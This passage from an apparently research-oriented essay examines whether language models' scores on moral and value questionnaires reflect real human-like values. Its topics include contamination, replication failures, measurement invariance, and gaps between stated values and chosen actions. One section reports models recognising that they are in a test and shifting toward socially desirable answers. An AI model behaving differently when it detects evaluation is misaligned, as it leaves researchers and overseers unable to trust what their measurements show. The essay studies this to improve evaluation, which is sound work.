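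Recall of a particular experiment seems a better explanation for one result from Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named Asch's study and told the model to be warm and cooperative, the model conformed 46% of the time in the textbook version and 4% in the invented one. The model made more mistakes on the symbol strings even without a group, which complicates the comparison.

The name could also act as an instruction. A model told that it is in a conformity experiment may conclude that it should conform, whether or not it knows anything about Asch. Giving the experiment the wrong name would help settle this, but the researchers haven't tried it. Naming the experiment also didn't always have an effect. Without the cooperative persona, neither of the two Llama models conformed more than about 1% of the time in any condition. The framing test used only gpt-oss-120B.

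These experiments concern general biases, so they don't show whether models recite Schwartz's circle. But they suggest a risk for questionnaires as famous as his or the MFQ, whose wording may identify the test almost as clearly as its name would.

### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in an experiment without being told. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models into a simulated asset market based on earlier laboratory studies and had them explain each price prediction. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in 1,800 explanations from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, usually where the model was working out how to maximise its earnings. o3 also occasionally mentioned "previous experiments" and the name Hommes, one of the keywords the researchers had chosen as signs that a model knew the earlier work.

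Recognition is a separate problem from contamination, because a model can recognise a kind of test without having seen that particular one. Forty short statements with the same rating scale look like a psychological questionnaire even if they are new. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes earlier work in which several older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, shifted their answers towards desirable traits once they had seen enough items to infer that they were taking a test. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding when people do it. *The Personality Trap* (2026) warns that questionnaires may partly measure this habit in models, rather than any stable trait.

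Socially desirable answers could even imitate part of Schwartz's circle. Suppose a model's answers are more socially desirable on some runs than on others. On those runs it will probably rate benevolence and universalism higher and power lower. Across many runs, benevolence ratings will then rise as power ratings fall, and a researcher will recover the theory's opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. This would less clearly produce the other opposition, between openness to change and conservation, because neither side is as obviously the more desirable answer. A full circle would therefore be harder to explain this way than a single opposition.

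*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion by comparing a model's answers under different instructions. It tries to reduce the distortion by having models choose between statements that sound equally desirable, so that a bias toward desirable answers doesn't favour either one. The study concerns personality, but the same approach could work for values. Statements about benevolence and power would be difficult to match for desirability, though, since the theory is partly about which goals benefit other people.

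### Predicting results that nobody had published

Recall can't explain all of models' success at recovering findings, because they can also predict results that could not have been in their training text. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and 476 measured effects, and had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at .85, at least matching human forecasters. The correlation was .90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training text. If GPT-4 had mainly been recalling results, it should have done worse on these.

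A version of this work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In a commentary, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. He also warns that a system can predict how people respond without understanding why.

Other studies also suggest that models learn something general. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at .89, about the same as the combined forecasts of 119 human experts (.87), while GPT-3.5's correlated at .07. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210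 past experiments. The training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in studies it had never seen.

These results are evidence against simple recall of a published finding, but we would also expect them from a good general script. Whether that is a problem depends on the claim. For the descriptive claim, a script that correctly predicts new experiments is close to what we want, since it amounts to general knowledge about people. Hewitt and colleagues' results support this claim, at least for the direction and ranking of effects in American surveys.

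This evidence does not support the possession claim. The 119 experts predicted the experiment's results about as well as GPT-4 did, but their accuracy does not show that they shared the participants' reactions.

### Is it a fault to learn values from text?

It would be odd to disqualify a model's values just because it learned them from other people's words, since that standard would disqualify most people's values too. People learn much of their morality from parents, stories, religious teaching and arguments with friends. Someone who first heard from a grandmother that cruelty is wrong can still sincerely believe it.

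Some claims are about what a model can learn from text. Caliskan and colleagues tested whether ordinary writing contains the associations that psychologists find in people, so the preference for flowers over insects had to come from the text. Similarly, a language model might learn that tradition goes with religiosity from millions of remarks by religious and non-religious people. It would then have inferred something about people from evidence they produced. A model that learned the link from a summary of Schwartz's theory would give the same answer, but it would be repeating his discovery.

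The possession claim depends on what the model can do with what it learned. A child who has learned that hurting people is wrong can usually apply this to a new kind of injury, and will notice when a story changes from shaming an old man to shaving him. A student who has memorised last year's exam answers may do perfectly until the teacher changes a question. On the reworded scenarios, GPT-4o-mini behaved more like the student. GPT-5 did well on new scenarios, which suggests it had learned something more general about moral judgment, although it could still have been describing other people's judgments.

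The comparison with people is limited because a child learns about cruelty partly by being hurt and seeing others hurt, while a model trained on text has only descriptions. Some philosophers will think this difference is decisive, and others will think it matters only if it changes what the model does. Even a model that always gave the right answer might not be responding to the right considerations, which some researchers call the facsimile problem.

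The kind of text still makes a practical difference. A model trained on novels, letters and arguments learns from people, including their mistakes. If it learns from psychology papers, it also picks up any mistakes psychologists have made about people.

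## Are the findings themselves true of people?

Published findings in psychology are often wrong. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello et al., 2018) retested 28 of them with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and only 15 (54%) replicated. A model that reproduced all 28 would be wrong about people on the 13 that didn't replicate. The team didn't choose the findings at random, so we can't apply the 54% to psychology as a whole, but the result is a reason to check a finding before using it as a target.

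Several of the 28 concern moral judgment. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Finding | Original study | *Many Labs 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting a trolley is more acceptable than pushing a man in front of it | 2.50 (2,646) | 1.35 (6,842) |
| Killing as a side effect is more acceptable than killing as a means, with no pushing | 0.34 (2,612) | 0.25 (7,923) |
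| Harmful side effects seem more intentional than helpful ones | 1.45 (78) | 1.75 (7,982) |
| A man who accidentally hurts a baby is more responsible than a baby who hurts a man | 0.80 (69) | 0.95 (8,002) |
| Loyalty, authority and sanctity matter more to the political right | 0.52 (1,548) | 0.29 (6,966) |
| Care and fairness matter more to the political left | 0.43 (1,548) | 0.27 (6,970) |
| Copying out a story of wrongdoing makes cleaning products more desirable | 1.02 (27) | 0.00 (7,001) |

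### Dilemmas and side effects

The contrast between diverting the trolley and pushing the man shrank by almost half in the replication but was still very large. In the original study, 89% of people accepted diverting it and 11% accepted pushing. In the replication, the figures were 71% and 17%.

The explanation for the contrast is less certain. One possibility is the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. The two scenarios in the table's second row test this more directly, because both involve only throwing a switch. In one, the trolley stops because it hits a man. In the other, a heavy object behind him would have stopped it anyway. Acceptance differed by only 11 percentage points (53% against 64%), so most of the larger contrast seems to depend on something else, such as the pushing. A model that recovers the larger contrast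 might therefore be responding to physical force without representing the doctrine.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs et al., 2022) tested the effects of personal force and intention in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. In the trolley dilemmas, people in all three clusters found a sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force, with effects of 0.29, 0.51 and 0.38 respectively. An earlier American study had also found that force matters more when the death is the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues used Bayes factors to test for this interaction, comparing how likely the data were with and without the effect, and required a value of at least 10. In their main analysis of the trolley dilemmas, the Bayes factor was far above 10 in the Western cluster, but 9.4 in the Southern cluster and 0.6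 in the Eastern.

The interaction may still exist outside the West, where the team had planned for 1,800 people per cluster after exclusions but ended up with 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern one. For now, though, the interaction is a well-supported target only for claims about Westerners.

Human participants can also have seen the test material before. Of the 27,502 people whom Bago and colleagues recruited, 53% already knew about dilemmas of this kind. In *Many Labs 2*, the trolley effect was somewhat smaller among people who knew the problem (1.20) than among those who didn't (1.47). But the interaction that Bago and colleagues found was as large or larger when they included the people who knew such dilemmas. Familiarity therefore affects the size of these effects but doesn't account for them.

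The finding about side effects comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In one scenario, a businessman starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment. In the other, he knows that it will help the environment. He doesn't care about the effect in either case. Most people think he harmed the environment intentionally, but few think he helped it intentionally. The effect was larger in the replication than in the original study of 78 people.

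Experimental philosophy, the field to which Knobe's study belongs, has a fairly good replication record. In a project led by Florian Cova, research teams repeated 40 of the field's studies and obtained the original result about 70% of the time.

The result about the man and the baby also held up, but almost anyone could have guessed it, so Knobe's less obvious effect is a harder test of a model.

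### Disgust and cleanliness

The evidence is much weaker that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. In these experiments, researchers disgust people with something unrelated to the act they are judging, such as a foul smell, a dirty desk or the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. *Incidental disgust and moral judgment* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 of these experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found an average effect size of 0.11. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03.

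Among the published studies, smaller ones tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this using trim-and-fill, which uses the asymmetry in the results to estimate how many studies are missing, then fills in estimated results for them. The average effect fell to −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The correction involves some guesswork, because small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, but the unpublished studies support the same conclusion.

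Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 may be too high. Someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that annoyance could make their judgments harsher even if disgust has no effect.

Tastes and smells had stronger effects than pictures. One of the largest effects in the collection came from a 2011 experiment in which 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral and then judged six moral vignettes. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated it across many laboratories in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020). The replication failed, according to FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a public record of replications. Every confidence interval included zero, and the Bayes factors favoured no effect. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) also reports no effect of disgust on behaviour in three replications with 1,239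 participants in total.

The finding about cleaning products did not replicate. In the original study, 27 people copied by hand a story in which the narrator either helped or sabotaged a coworker. Those who copied the sabotage story then rated cleaning products such as soap as more desirable than the others did. In the replication, the two groups gave the same average rating, 3.95 out of 7.

Defenders of this research have objected to some of the failed replications. One of these repeated a study in which people who had washed their hands, or read words about cleanliness, judged wrongdoing more leniently. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* points out that 41% of the ratings in the replication were at "extremely wrong", compared with 28% in the original, which could have hidden an effect. This objection is reasonable, although the other 59% of the ratings still had room to become harsher.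 It doesn't apply to the ratings of the cleaning products, which averaged near the middle of the scale.

There is much better evidence that people who are *generally* more easily disgusted also tend to condemn more. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of .23 in data from 72,443 people. Landy and Goodwin note that other traits could explain such a link, since conservatives are on average both more easily disgusted and more punitive. A researcher who wants to use "the link between disgust and morality" as a target therefore has to say which link. A model could reasonably describe easily disgusted people as stricter, but if its own verdicts become harsher after it reads about a foul smell, it is showing an effect that people probably don't show.

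### The five foundations and the value circle

*Many Labs 2* confirmed the political differences in Moral Foundations Theory, though at little more than half their original size. Those differences are in how strongly people endorse each group of foundations. Confirming them does not establish that there are five foundations, and most studies of models' internal directions depend on that being true.

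The usual test is factor analysis. If the theory is right, people's answers to the care items should form one group, their answers to the fairness items another, and so on. In 2020, Iurino and Saucier tested a short version of the MFQ in 27 countries and found that the five-group structure did not fit the answers well across countries. The problem could lie in the items rather than the theory, but a researcher who uses the MFQ to check an AI model can't tell which.

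In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Jesse Graham (one of the theory's founders) and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which they developed with data from 25 populations. It measures six foundations instead of five because it divides fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match what people contribute. A method that recovers the original five foundations has therefore recovered a list that the theory's own supporters have since changed.

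In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, sanctity, or purity, was one of the foundations that the models separated most clearly from the rest, but it may not be a distinct moral mechanism in people. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, the main evidence that it is distinct is its supposedly unique connection with disgust, which researchers still dispute. If the connection were unique, we might expect induced disgust to affect judgments of purity violations more than judgments of other wrongs, but Landy and Goodwin found no such difference. People do use distinctive words for impure acts, and those words may be all a language model needs to separate purity from the other foundations.

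Schwartz's circle has a stronger record. Researchers have found roughly the same arrangement of values in samples from dozens of countries, although neighbouring values are often hard to tell apart. When Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz analysed the European Social Survey in 2008, they could distinguish only seven values across 20 countries because some neighbours were too closely related. In Schwartz's theory, neighbouring values overlap, so this result casts more doubt on the number ten than on the circle. The order of the values and the two main oppositions are therefore safer targets than ten separate values.

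### Which people?

Many psychology findings come from societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). If a model matches a finding from American students, it may represent human values in general or only the values of people like those students. We can't tell which from the match, because both hypotheses predict it. The second is already quite plausible, since much of the text that models learn from comes from these same societies.

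This would matter less if moral psychology were much the same everywhere, and some evidence suggests that parts of it are. Klein and colleagues found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples across the 28 findings they tested. The size of an effect depended more on the effect being studied than on who took part.

Most of these findings, however, are contrasts between two conditions, and contrasts seem to hold across cultures better than absolute levels do. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas in which one person dies to save several. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability. But they differed considerably in how acceptable they found them, and *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes that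 acceptance was significantly lower in Eastern than in Western countries.

Moral judgments vary more widely when small-scale societies are included. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifices for the greater good among a farming population in Nicaragua. Both results would be hard to predict from a general idea of what "non-Western" people think.

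A study that compares a model's ratings with people's average ratings compares levels, which can differ between countries. If 70% of people in one country accept an act and 40% in another do, no single answer from a model can match both. Saying that the model agrees with people then means that it agrees with the people in the study's sample.

Researchers could avoid this by asking a model to estimate the answers of each country separately. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Graham and Atari did so in *Moral stereotyping in large language models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that they had survey answers on the six revised foundations from 90,802 people in 48 countries. They asked several OpenAI models how the average person in each country would answer the same items from 1 to 5,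 ten times per item. For each country, they then calculated the distance between the two profiles:

distance = √[sum, over the six foundations, of (model's estimate − people's average)²]

A model that missed every foundation by half a point would have a distance of about 1.2. The largest distances were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Distance doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. In a separate analysis of direction, the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated equality and purity almost everywhere.

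Language doesn't seem to be the main cause. The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, and the models still underestimated people's moral concern in the non-Western countries. The pattern also appeared with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The human data came from online samples, which probably overrepresent educated and well-connected people. This could account for some of the gap, although the team adjusted the main survey for age and sex.

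The OpenAI models in this study were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but the result still bears directly on the descriptive claim. Checking only against Americans would have missed the underestimates for Nigeria and Morocco.

### Failed findings as negative controls

Findings that turned out to be false can still serve as negative controls, which are tests that should come out negative if the method is sound. If a model reproduces an effect that thousands of people failed to show, it has learned something other than how people behave, quite possibly the claims in the published literature.

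Suppose an effect has failed to replicate, and a model that tracks people would show it 5% of the time, while a model that had learned the literature would show it 60% of the time. If the model shows the effect, the odds that it tracks people rather than the literature fall by a factor of 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05). If it doesn't, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.40). By comparison, recovering a finding that nearly any model would recover raises the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

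The study of cleaning products would suit this purpose well. A model can read the story and rate the products, and the human result is precise, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.04. The original study also included products unrelated to cleaning, and their ratings did not change. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave significant results for most of the effects that people had not shown, and the unrelated products would help distinguish between two explanations for such a result. A model that reacts to any change in a prompt should shift its ratings of both kinds of product, while one that has learned the published effect should shift only its ratings of the soap and toothpaste.

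Even then, the model might have learned the association from common English phrases such as "dirty tricks" and "a clean conscience" rather than from the published study. The psychologists may have got the idea from such phrases too. The result would still count against the claim that the model tracks people, but it wouldn't prove that the model learned the association from the study.

The bitter-drink experiment is harder to adapt because a model can't drink anything. A prompt could ask it to imagine the taste, but that would be a different experiment. Landy and Goodwin found essentially no effect when people only imagined, read about or remembered something disgusting, so a model that judged more harshly after such a prompt would not be responding as people did in the most similar human experiments.

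### Can models tell which findings will fail?

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* comes close to running such controls, although its aim was to find a cheap way to flag doubtful studies. The researchers tested GPT-4o and three small open models, all from 2024, on 14 text-based studies from *Many Labs 2*, nine of which had replicated in people and five of which had not. They collected 1,000 responses per set-up and used several settings for how random the answers were. They counted a study as predicted to replicate if the model's answers showed a significant effect in the original direction.

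The team reports F1 scores of up to 77%, for Mistral 7B. For predictions like these, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

At the setting that produced this score, the best headline result, Mistral gave usable answers for 11 studies, seven of which had replicated. It had five hits, one false alarm and two misses, for an F1 of 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. Predicting success for every study would have given seven hits, four false alarms and no misses, for a slightly higher F1 of 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78.

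Mistral does look better on another measure. Of the six studies it predicted would replicate, five had (83%), compared with 64% of all 11 studies. With so few studies, though, someone picking six at random would do at least as well about one time in five. This was also one of the best results from 15 combinations of model and setting.

GPT-4o's results are more worrying. At the most random of its three settings, it showed three of the five effects that people had failed to show:

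| Effect that failed in people | *Many Labs 2* | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue their goals | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| People prefer a film star's kiss to $50 more often when either prize is unlikely | −0.08 | 0.37 |
| A director who encourages gay kissing seems to act more intentionally than one who encourages kissing in general | −0.02 | 0.46 |

The original kissing study interpreted this kind of difference as a sign of intuitive disapproval of homosexuality. A researcher who treated GPT-4o's result as a successful recovery of that finding could have concluded that the model disapproves too. But the replication gives no reason to interpret the ratings that way even in people.

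The rest of GPT-4o's results don't fit the idea that it had learned the literature. At the same setting, it showed only two of the six replicated effects for which it gave usable answers. It reversed the less-is-better effect, which is well established in people, and did not recover the political difference in moral foundations at any setting. A model that repeated what psychologists had published should have shown these effects too. Its answers also changed with the setting, and at the two less random ones it showed only one of the five effects that had failed to replicate. When it recovered Knobe's effect, the effect size was at least 10.39, compared with 1.75 in people.

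A model can also pass a negative control for the wrong reason. The team counted uniform answers as a failure to replicate, since they leave no effect to measure. At its least random setting, Mistral gave answers too uniform to analyse in most of the studies. Uniform answers look like a correct prediction whenever people showed no effect, even if the model would have given the same answer to almost any question.

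*Many Labs 2* appeared in 2018, well before the developers trained these models. If a model shows no effect of disorder on people's goals, it may have learned how people behave, or it may be reproducing reports in its training data that the finding failed to replicate. To rule out the second explanation, researchers would need failed replications that were still unpublished when the model was trained.

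## Do the scores mean the same in a model as in a person?

A finding that is true of people may not mean the same thing in a model, even if the model reproduces it without having read it and without help from the method. Someone who says that helping others is important to them usually cares about others at least a little. A model could give the same answer because its training rewarded kind-sounding replies. The possession claim depends on telling these cases apart.

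### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face this problem whenever they give a questionnaire to a new group. They usually assume that a trait such as benevolence affects the answer to an item roughly like this:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one point. Suppose people have a baseline of 1 and a loading of 0.8, while a model has a baseline of 3 and a loading of 0.3. Ignoring error, a person and a model with a benevolence of 4 would both answer 4.2. But with a benevolence of 2, the person would answer 2.6 and the model 3.6. A researcher who scored the model as if it were a person would put its benevolence at 3.25 instead of 2.

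Measurement invariance rules this out. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define it as

*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

where *F* is the distribution of the answers *x*, *w* is the level of the trait and *v* is the group. In other words, if two respondents are equally benevolent, knowing that one is a person and the other a model doesn't help anyone predict their answers. There are also weaker forms. If only the loadings are equal, researchers can compare how traits relate to each other in the two groups. To compare average scores as well, they need equal baselines.

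Validating a questionnaire on people doesn't show what the loadings or baselines are in a model. The definition also covers only respondents that have the trait. A model nearly always gives some answer, so researchers can calculate a benevolence score for it whether or not it has anything like benevolence.

Sühr and colleagues found a clear difference in how models and people answer, with models tending more to agree with statements that contradict each other. Many personality tests include items with opposite meanings, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and researchers reverse the scores for the second kind. If someone answers 4 out of 5 to the first and 2 to the second, the 2 becomes a 4 and the answers are consistent. After reversing the scores, Sühr and colleagues subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the others. This gives zero for a consistent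 respondent and a positive number for one who tends to agree with everything. The average was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all of which are now old models. GPT-4's figure was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

A higher rating on any of the MFQ's 30 items raises the score, so a model that tends to give high ratings will appear to care strongly about all five foundations. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire often subtract each respondent's average rating from that respondent's scores, which removes most of this effect.

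### One respondent or a population?

Factor analysis, the standard way to check what a questionnaire measures, needs respondents who differ from one another. A few hundred people will naturally differ, but researchers testing a language model have to decide what counts as a respondent.

Researchers have tried at least three ways to get a sample of respondents from language models. One is to run the same model hundreds of times and treat each run as a respondent, but the runs differ only because of the randomness in how the model picks its words. Another is to give the model a different persona each time, but the results then depend on the chosen personas and may show only what the model knows about different kinds of people. The third is to treat each model as one respondent. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving a personality test to 244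 models from 49 families. This is the closest equivalent to comparing people, although models from the same family share much of their training and so aren't independent.

The choice matters because traits can be related differently within one respondent than between respondents. Faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones, for example, even though each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Most of the evidence for Schwartz's circle and the moral foundations comes from differences between people, so we shouldn't necessarily expect to find these patterns in repeated runs of one model, even one with human-like values.

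### Factors that did not match

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality tests to 365 people. They also ran the tests about 400 times each on GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, treating each run as a respondent. One test measures six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. They had to leave the newer GPT-4 version out of the factor analysis because it gave the same answer to some items every time.

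On the six-trait test, people's answers formed groups that largely matched the theory, while the models' answers formed mostly arbitrary groups. In both GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so the models' answers seemed to vary with the wording more than with any trait. On the dark-traits test, the models' answers had too little in common for a factor analysis.

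Researchers who looked only at average scores could easily have missed this. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, from −.33 to −.57. The older GPT-4 also showed negative correlations, from −.22 to −.24. No sensible traits lay behind its scores, but the correlations alone would look like a successful, if somewhat weak, recovery of a known finding. GPT-3.5 failed even this simple check, since its more "honest" runs also scored higher on every dark trait, with correlations of about .4.

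Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a model is like a population. They argue that even if a model is more like an individual, honesty should still correlate with lower scores on the dark traits. The example of the typists shows why this needn't follow. If a model had a stable character and its answers varied only by chance, we would learn very little about that character from repeated runs.

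Sühr and colleagues used the second approach, giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a hundred short personas each. None of the models reproduced the five clean factors that people's answers form on the same test. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, still looked excellent, at 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4 compared with 0.87 for people. Alpha measures how consistently a set of items varies together, which can happen even if the items don't measure the intended trait.

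The contrast with people is less sharp than it sounds, at least for GPT-4. When Sühr and colleagues tested how well a single factor explained the items for each trait, the comparative fit index was 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people, too low in both cases. With three sub-factors per trait, people's fit rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to about 0.5. Neither team could formally test measurement invariance, because the test first requires an acceptable fit in each group and the models' factor structure fitted too poorly.

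These were personality tests, and their results may not apply to values. Personality items often ask about experiences a model doesn't have, such as being bored in an art gallery, whereas a model could more plausibly have something like a view on whether equality matters. Schwartz's theory also expects neighbouring values to overlap, so it doesn't predict the clearly separate factors that personality researchers look for. But the closest evidence on values is no more encouraging. When Ye and colleagues compared 33 models under various prompts, Schwartz's ten values fitted the results very badly.

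### Known relations without the expected behaviour

We can also judge a test by whether its scores predict what a respondent does. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examined this for tests of sexism, racism and morality in 17 models, treating each model as one respondent. The models ranged from the very small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

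The models' scores showed three correlations also found in people. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (.47). Models that gave more weight to authority scored higher on benevolent sexism (.43), which includes the idea that men should cherish and protect women. Models that gave more weight to fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37), which includes the claim that women are too easily offended. Jung and colleagues treat this as evidence of convergent validity.

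These three results are fairly weak evidence, because with 17 respondents a correlation has to reach nearly .5 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. All three also have simpler explanations. A model that is better at spotting offensive statements will reject both the sexist and the racist ones, and will probably endorse fairness too. The link between authority and benevolent sexism may arise partly because one of the MFQ's authority items says that men and women have different roles to play in society.

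Jung and colleagues then gave the models a realistic task for each construct. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women with the same ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotypical words in the letters. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in whether they said they were Black or white. The researchers measured how much better off the recommended neighbourhoods were for white users than for Black users.

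In both cases, the test scores correlated negatively with behaviour. Models that looked less racist on the questionnaire tended to steer Black users more strongly towards poorer areas. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods grew steadily with model size, from 0.86 to 3.21 on the researchers' index.

Knowledge could explain much of this. A small model may know too little about the neighbourhoods of Phoenix to steer anyone, and the smallest model in the study showed almost no gap (0.01). Larger models know more about neighbourhoods and also know which questionnaire answers sound racist. These differences in knowledge would produce a negative correlation whatever the models' attitudes were. The questionnaire would still be no more useful, because a developer who relied on it would have picked the wrong models.

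The measure of sexism is also flawed because its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". English uses "her" for a woman where it would use either "him" or "his" for a man, so two letters identical except for the name and pronouns would usually count as biased. This raises every model's score and may change the models' ranking, since some use pronouns more than others.

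### The moral-advice task

For morality, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, some from an existing collection and others adapted from Reddit posts. In one, an employee has to decide whether to tell her colleagues about an event from which her boss has deliberately excluded them. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice favoured a particular action, and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample of 100. A model's score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported that foundation. Centaur couldn't follow the instructions well enough to take part, which left 16 models:

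| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | .56 | .44 to .64 |
| Fairness | 43 | .65 | .59 to .71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | .37 | .32 to .46 |
| Authority | 60 | .28 | .23 to .34 |
| Sanctity | 44 | .51 | .39 to .57 |

The averages resemble the profile Kirgis found, in which models gave more weight than people did to care and fairness, and less to loyalty and authority. But the dilemmas for different foundations weren't equally balanced, so we can't conclude much from the resemblance. Jung and colleagues asked whether models with higher MFQ scores for a foundation also gave advice that supported it more often. For all five foundations, the correlation was either negative or weakly positive. A model's authority score, for example, was little or no guide to how often it would advise deferring to a boss.

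The narrow ranges make this result less decisive. On sanctity, 14 of the 16 models scored between .49 and .57. On fairness, scores differed between models about as much as a single model's scores typically differed between runs. Jung and colleagues averaged five runs, which removes most of that noise, but a questionnaire can't predict differences in behaviour that hardly exist. With only 16 models, the researchers could also have missed a modest positive correlation.

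Some of the dilemmas are questionable measures of the foundations too. In one loyalty dilemma, reporting an underperforming colleague to the manager counts as the loyal choice, although many people would call it disloyal. In a care dilemma about a gentle pet dog that has seriously injured a child, advice to spare the dog counts against care. Advice that leaned equally both ways did not count as support, so a model that hedged more would score lower on every foundation. The mismatch could therefore come from the advice task, the MFQ or both.

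Another possible cause is that the MFQ scores are unstable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the models kept only 58% of their MFQ answers on average, compared with 88% when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon. Newer models may have a different problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62% of its answers when the order was reversed and 67% when the punctuation changed, so most of its changes seem random rather than caused by the order.

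Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited range of models and used only one task per construct. Another task might show a better match. But their results show how a test can reproduce known relations with other tests and still fail to predict behaviour. Two questionnaires share a format, and a model can answer both by choosing the most acceptable option. When it writes a letter or gives advice, it has no list of options to choose from. Much of the evidence from steering has the same problem, because studies often measure the effect of an internal direction by the model's answers to a questionnaire.

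### Stated values and chosen actions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for Schwartz's values in *Knowing But Not Doing*, and included people. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote an action to express each of the ten values, and the team turned these into 15,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one, a father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house without consulting the boy's mother. The mother's options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to clarify what they had agreed.

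Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 55 Americans answered these questions and Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. Each American answered a little over 100 of the scenario questions, and the team analysed the 47 people who passed enough attention checks. Each group had two profiles of ten numbers, one showing how important it rated each value and the other showing how often it chose the action that expressed that value.

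The models closely reproduced people's average profiles, with a correlation of .91 for stated values and .99 for chosen actions. But stated values predicted chosen actions poorly, with a correlation of .32 for the models and .41 for people.

Misunderstanding the values doesn't explain why the models failed. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that best expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time, close to the 91.3% that two experts scored on a sample.

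The "actions" were still answers to multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't show what the models would do. People may also choose an option because it is sensible advice, regardless of the value it expresses. For example, proposing a calm conversation is often a better idea than pulling rank. This could explain why the models made almost identical choices (correlations of .99 to 1.00 between every pair) and why their average choices matched people's so closely.

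### People are inconsistent too

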